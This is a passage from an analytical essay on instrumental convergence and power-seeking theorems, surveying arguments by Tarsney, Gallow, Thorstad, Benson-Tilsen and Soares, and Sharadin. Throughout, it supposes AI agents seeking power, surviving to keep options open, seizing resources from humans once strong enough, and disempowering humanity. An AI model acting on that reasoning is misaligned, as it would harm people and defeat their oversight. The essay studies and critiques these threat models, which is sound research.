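Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this difficulty. An agent with absolute power can also randomise, so every possible lottery is available to it. Its set of lotteries contains every other state's set, so absolute power is the greatest state in the inclusion order, and no expected utility maximiser prefers any other state.

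Some agents, however, such as one with utilities (0, 1, 1), do as well by striking out a prize as they would with absolute power, because this guarantees that they avoid their worst outcome. Naming a prize guarantees nothing, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all three prizes strictly prefers absolute power to the naming game.

Absolute power is an idealisation, but Tarsney argues that coming close to it is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent could get any prize it named with probability 0.98, with probability 0.01 for each of the other two. For utilities (0, 1, 1), this option is worth 0.99, slightly less than striking out a prize. If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 98% of agents would still choose this option over striking out a prize. The theorem that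 no complete ranking exists therefore only slightly weakens predictions about agents with a good chance of getting this much power.

Tarsney thinks that if even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything of the kind, as in the human world today, convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

One person's absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. People become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

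### Are these results true by definition?

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that power is useful by definition if having it requires no sacrifice. Under the same condition, birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in this sense too, but nobody concludes from this that intelligent machines will collect candles.

Tarsney replies that his first two propositions are elementary but still informative. They imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach a state with more power. They also cover several items on the usual lists of convergent goals, including survival and information. An agent might learn something, without giving anything up, before choosing an action. If it ignores what it learns and acts as it would have anyway, it faces the same lottery over final outcomes as before. Such information therefore never removes a lottery from the set available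 to the agent, and may add some. (This is close to a theorem by I. J. Good from 1966.) Tarsney finds the case for money and energy weaker, because it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that they help with every end.

Both have a point. The hard part of arguing that survival is useful is showing that a living agent can get whatever lottery it would face if it were dead, and Proposition 1 doesn't help with that. Once we have shown it, the ranking follows almost immediately. The ranking also doesn't measure how large an advantage is. A free candle and a free fortune both rank at least as high as nothing.

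The triviality objection is much weaker against the results that relabel outcomes. These results compare states whose sets of lotteries do not contain one another, and no definition guarantees which state a random agent will choose. The results assume symmetry, so their value depends on how good that assumption is.

### Which outcomes should be symmetric?

Symmetry treats all outcomes alike, but this requires first deciding what counts as one outcome. Thorstad shows how much depends on this choice with a problem he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it.

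In the earlier example, with one shutdown state and two places in a room, at least two-thirds of the arrangements of any goal make the room at least as good as shutdown. If Dreamland, which has eight dream states, replaces shutdown, at least four-fifths of the arrangements make Dreamland at least as good as the room. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then Dreamland is an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them alike, they give up the counting method that made shutdown unattractive.

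The reply is sensible, but it conflicts with symmetry. If the dream states tend to have similar utilities and the other states don't, swapping a dream state with a place in the room changes the distribution. A symmetric distribution can't represent some outcomes as more alike than others.

Gallow raises a similar question about how much detail an outcome includes. He calls a decision small-world if different choices can lead to the same outcome, and grand-world if each outcome includes the choice that led to it. He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions, because an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might mind taking time off to gather resources. In a grand-world decision, two options never share an outcome, so neither option's set of lotteries can contain the other's.

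He makes stronger assumptions about random goals than Tarsney does. Every outcome has the same average utility, each utility is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and the utilities are independent. An agent making a single decision between two acts is then equally likely to prefer either. This also holds in small worlds, so under these assumptions any two of the prize wheels tie.

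Some tendencies remain even in grand worlds. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and each day can either take the prize and stop or wait for the next. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent waits with probability 4/5. Gallow concludes that random agents lean towards acts that allow more choices later. This tendency can favour risking death. If a safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette lets the agent choose again, he finds that an agent that picks a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

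Even with an agreed list of outcomes, we can't tell how probable arrangements are by counting them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Thorstad argues the point with the example of a man who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that man. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most arrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one, because his upbringing hasn't changed.

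## From usefulness to pursuit, premise by premise

Something can be useful for nearly every goal without anyone trying to get it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. To get from "A is more useful than B" to "agents will seek A", we need at least four premises:

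1. The order ranks the options that the agent actually faces.
2. The agent gains more from reaching the higher state than it loses in getting there.
3. The agent's goals are like the ones that the theorem counts.
4. The agent plans well enough to act on the ranking.

This list is a reconstruction, but most of the published objections to the convergence thesis bear on one of these premises.

### Are the agent's options ranked?

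An agent can't use free operations to reach a strictly higher state. If the description of its state includes everything it could give up, the only states it can be sure of reaching rank no higher than its own. The order may not rank those states against each other. For example, someone with £300,000 can buy a house or start a business. Having the money ranks above both, but neither ranks above the other, because converting either into the other would lose money.

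Tarsney, who thinks real choices rarely avoid such trade-offs, replies that an idealised ranking can still teach us something. Game theorists have learned a lot from studying infinitely repeated games, though no real game goes on forever. This reply is fair when the possibilities an agent closes off matter to hardly any goals, as when a machine accepts the use of a second computer, but it doesn't help with the house and the business.

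### What the move costs

An order can show that A is better than B for an agent, but not by how much, so it sets no price on getting from B to A. Suppose A is worth 0.8 to an agent, B is worth 0.6 and failure is worth 0. The agent can stay in B, or it can try for A and fail with probability p. Trying is at least as good as staying when

(1 − p) × 0.8 + p × 0 ≥ 0.6,

which means that p can be at most 25%. In general, the highest risk that the agent will accept is

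(u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(failure)).

Other utilities give very different limits:

| A | B | Failure | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.25% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 80% |

All four agents rank A above B and B above failure, so the order doesn't distinguish them. Rescaling an agent's utilities leaves the fraction unchanged. We can therefore compare the risks that two agents would accept, even though we can't compare their utilities.

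If B's lotteries all lie inside A's, away from the edge, Tarsney's results imply that every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk to reach A rather than B, but the risk may be tiny. If A only adds some lotteries to B's, an agent that gains nothing from the extra ones will accept no risk.

Some defenders of the convergence thesis reply that acquiring resources and power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. He is right about what the machine gives up, such as time it could have spent calculating the digits of π. His answer is less convincing about the probability of failure, which depends on the machine's abilities. An attempt that fails half the time is too risky for the first agent in the table. A more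 capable agent with the same goals might fail only one time in ten, and it would make the attempt.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe an agent that can sometimes gather resources without lasting loss. Its universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of one term for each region's final state.

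They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and returns everything it uses, so that the resources it borrows act as a catalyst. A "free lunch" doesn't need to borrow anything. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which eventually repay the energy that went into them. (Strictly, their definition requires every step to return what it used, so solar panels qualify only if a single step lasts long enough for them to pay for themselves.)

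Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. They prove that:

- If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of the agent's best plans can spare, then at least one best plan gathers resources there.
- If the new resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every best plan gathers resources there.

A third theorem extends the second to a region the agent does care about. Every best plan still gathers resources there if the gain elsewhere exceeds the greatest difference the region's own state could make to the agent.

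They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a 0 to a 1 costs one unit. The agent wants 1s, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. For example, suppose people live in region h, which contains 0110, and region g contains 0001. Each 1 in g is worth one point. If the agent leaves h alone, it can end up with at most two 1s in g. Its best plans are different:

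| Value of each 1 in h | Region h at the end | Region g at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least three bits burned | Four 1s |
| ½ | Three bits burned, one 1 left | Four 1s |
| 2 | Four 1s | One 1, at least two bits burned |

The original 0110 doesn't survive in any of these cases. If the people in h wanted to keep it, they don't get what they wanted, whether the agent ignores their region or cares about it in its own way.

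The model makes it easy to satisfy the premise that resources are worth the effort of gathering. The agent acts in every region at once, and in the Bit Universe it can always add more steps to its plan, so gathering resources never takes time away from anything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that anyone who expects a powerful machine to leave people alone has to argue that the resources in people's surroundings wouldn't be worth taking. They find this implausible, because a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or roughly 3 kilowatt-hours. The existence of richer supplies in space doesn't change this, since the machine could take those as well.

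Their third theorem depends on how much the agent cares about a region compared with everything else. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the model therefore leads to a claim about trade-offs between values. That claim, if true, might well support fears of catastrophe, but instrumental convergence would contribute little to the argument.

### Trade, seizure and rivalry

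The agent in this model gathers resources by whatever method brings in the most. It trades with the people in a region as long as trade brings in more than force or any other method, and otherwise it seizes what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect trade only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Seizure can fail, so the earlier calculation applies here too. If successful seizure is worth 0.8 to the agent, trade is worth 0.6 and defeat is worth 0, the agent will fight only if its chance of defeat is below 25%. Raising the value of trade to 0.7 halves that limit, and making defeat worse also lowers it. The model leaves out most of this bargaining. The people in a region are just part of how the region responds to the agent, which the agent can predict.

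A ranking of A above B compares two states of a single agent, so by itself it doesn't imply that anyone else is worse off in A. That depends on what the agent gains. If it takes a unit of wood, nobody else can have that unit, but a cook who copies a recipe doesn't take it away from the original cook. Tarsney's pizza example shows that even absolute power need not be zero-sum. But if one of the friends in that example insists on anchovies and another refuses to have them, they can't both be certain of getting what they want.

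Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal. Disempowering them may sometimes be a poor way to keep options open. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that an agent that disempowers humanity could lose options because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

### Which goals do agents have?

Gallow gives each possible world a random value for the agent, and asks which acts the agent is then more likely to choose. He finds only three tendencies, which are to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources.

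The tendency to leave less to chance comes from averaging. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is the value of that world. If it might lead to either of two worlds, its expected utility is an average of their values, and a very good world will often be paired with a mediocre one. Acts with certain results are therefore more often the best option available, and also more often the worst.

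The effect is modest. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts whose results are certain and a third act that leads to one of two other worlds with equal probability. If the values of the worlds are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the agent chooses the third act about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%. If the third act could lead to any of a hundred worlds, the agent chooses it about 25% of the time. This can't fall below 25%, because Gallow proves that an agent facing n options chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided no two options can lead to the same world.

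This tendency even counts against cognitive enhancement, which is on Bostrom's list. An agent that enhances its own intelligence doesn't know what choices it will make afterwards, so enhancement seems to leave more to chance.

The rule that an agent should preserve its desires also has exceptions. Gallow imagines an agent with two buttons, whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent does best by its own standards if it lets its goal change repeatedly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

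One defender of the thesis objected to Gallow that control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what random agents would do in such a decision. His results about single decisions don't settle the question, but his finding that agents favour later choices gives the objection some support.

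An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney admits that no goal is then certain to attract every agent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's values, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still favour power on balance.

Thorstad (2024) questions whether we should reason from ignorance. Designers don't choose a machine's goals at random, and we want to know how machines will behave given their designers' choices. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Defenders can grant this and still worry. Tarsney considers an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "more than enough to worry about". But estimating that chance requires evidence about how people build machines, which the theorems don't provide.

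### How much does a goal need?

Bostrom also thinks that an agent with almost any goal would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. According to Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, whether this is true depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

One natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But more likely than what? Sharadin tests three baselines on an academic called Artie:

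- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get a job only if he leaves the hiring committee alone. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does.
- **Not doing this particular action.** Suppose an email to the head of department would guarantee him the job, and so would an email to the dean. If he would write to the dean whenever he didn't write to the head, then writing to the head doesn't raise his chances.
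- **The probability beforehand.** Artie will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance of getting tenure is 91%. If he publishes only now and then, his chance is 75%. Publishing now and then would therefore count as working against his goal, although it is far better than never publishing.

Sharadin's solution is to say only that one action *rather than another* promotes a goal. The usefulness order already has this form, because it always compares two states. Bostrom's claim then becomes several claims. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but many goals provide no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

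This argument doesn't affect the ranking of states. For the person who wants gum, having $1 million is as useful as having $1, so the richer state still ranks at least as high. Sharadin also mentions the goal of being middle-class, which extreme wealth rules out, but even that goal doesn't change the ranking if a millionaire can give money away at no cost. However, neither goal gives a reason to move from the moderate state to the extreme one.

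Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips suggests a reply. It is never completely certain of success, so more resources might always help a little. Suppose an agent cares only about getting its gum, is 99.9% likely to get it, and could raise this to 99.99% with vast resources. If a failed attempt would cost it the gum, the highest risk it would accept is

(0.9999 − 0.999) / 0.9999 ≈ 0.09%.

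So the reply works only for an agent that can acquire vast resources with almost no risk to its goal. That might be true of a very powerful machine, but it is a strong assumption.

Open-ended goals are a harder case for Sharadin's argument, since an agent that calculates digits of π can always use another computer. He answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them, and says that pursuing them is harder than pursuing moderate resources and can go wrong in worse ways. Only the second answer gets weaker as agents become more capable, because it depends on the difficulty and risk of the pursuit.

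Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes its goal with every grain it counts. Acquiring a fortune doesn't bring the world closer to that goal, so on this account Bostrom's claim fails. This objection is somewhat weak, though, because the account leaves out much of what makes a means useful. Its supporters usually combine it with probabilities for this reason, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

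### Useful power and catastrophe

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The robbery would put him in the state "rich, having robbed a bank", which doesn't rank above his present state given his goals.

The argument that machines will permanently disempower humanity therefore depends on what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to that extreme, whatever else they cared about. Some defenders argue that misaligned machines, whose goals differ from those people want them to have, would pursue power this far. Thorstad points out that a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned. The argument works only if machines care far too little about human disempowerment, or value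 something else enough to outweigh it.

Defenders reply that people can't state their values precisely, so a machine may end up with a crude substitute. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad answers that people no longer have to give machines goals in such a primitive form. He described the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which rejected the plan and gave moral reasons. But his 2024 paper distinguishes between understanding that something is wrong and being motivated to avoid it. An answer in a conversation is good evidence of understanding, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to carry out the plan.

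The same paper describes a "wise fool problem" in many arguments for catastrophe, which involve an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent or respond to reasons not to. Thorstad thinks that agents this capable would need far richer models than the simple forms of reinforcement learning often used in the theorems. This is a good reason to distrust the theorems' models, though it doesn't show that a more complex agent would have kinder goals.

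### Does the agent plan well enough?

Real agents overlook useful options, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical agent can maximise expected utility exactly. Their model therefore doesn't show when a limited agent would start to gather resources in dangerous ways, but they think it shows what a sufficiently capable agent would do if it found out how. They compare this to playing against a very strong chess program, where we can predict that the program will win even though we can't predict its next move.

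The comparison works because we know a chess program's goal. Greater ability makes an agent more likely to find the best route to its goal and may lower the risk of failure, but it doesn't make that goal any more like the ones counted in the theorems.

*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the world determines which plans would work and what trade-offs they involve, but not which plan an agent will pick. Suppose three plans for a task have success rates of 90%, 95% and 99%, and only the last involves seizing resources. An agent that picks the plan most likely to succeed will seize them. An agent that picks the simplest plan with a success rate above 85% may not, even though it has the same options.

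The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that agents could settle for any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would make a machine safe, because building another powerful agent to pursue the goal might count as good enough.

People also disagree about what planning well involves. Gallow describes a machine that wants only paperclips. A predictor who is never wrong has predicted whether the machine will hand over one paperclip tomorrow, and has already given it 100 paperclips if the prediction was yes. Today the machine will learn the prediction unless it pays 90 paperclips not to. Suppose it judges an act by how glad it would be to learn that it had chosen that act. Once it knew the prediction, it would keep its paperclip tomorrow, because handing it over could no longer be good news. The predictor would have foreseen this, so the machine would end up with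 nothing.

If the machine decides each step separately, it pays the 90 to stay ignorant, hands over the 1, and is left with 9. A machine that can commit to a plan doesn't pay the 90, still hands over the 1, and is left with 99. Lists of convergent goals usually include free information, yet the step-by-step planner pays to avoid it because what it learns would change its later choice, and the predictor has already responded to that choice.

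### Needing resources without seeking them

All four premises are about agents that choose. In 2026, a writer on AI alignment tried to work out how much of the convergence thesis remains without any choosing, using constructor theory. The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto developed this theory, which describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. The argument is that anything that lasts by repairing itself needs three things:

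- a stored recipe that it can copy reliably, as cells copy DNA
- a supply of resources and somewhere to put its waste
- a part that carries out repairs, which something must protect, repair or replace if the whole system is to outlast it

These requirements resemble goal preservation, resource acquisition and self-preservation, but a bacterium meets all of them. A system can therefore need resources to survive without planning to get more or tending to resist people who interfere.

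The writer proposes telling such systems apart by counting the different sets of possible futures that a system's design forces it to keep available as it maintains itself. Like counting distinct reachable sets, this doesn't show which options matter. The post leaves out the full mathematics, and physicists disagree about whether constructor theory makes useful new predictions, so the argument is a proposal, not an established result. It implies that today's AI systems probably already meet the requirements if we include the people who maintain them. The important change would come if the systems took over that maintenance.
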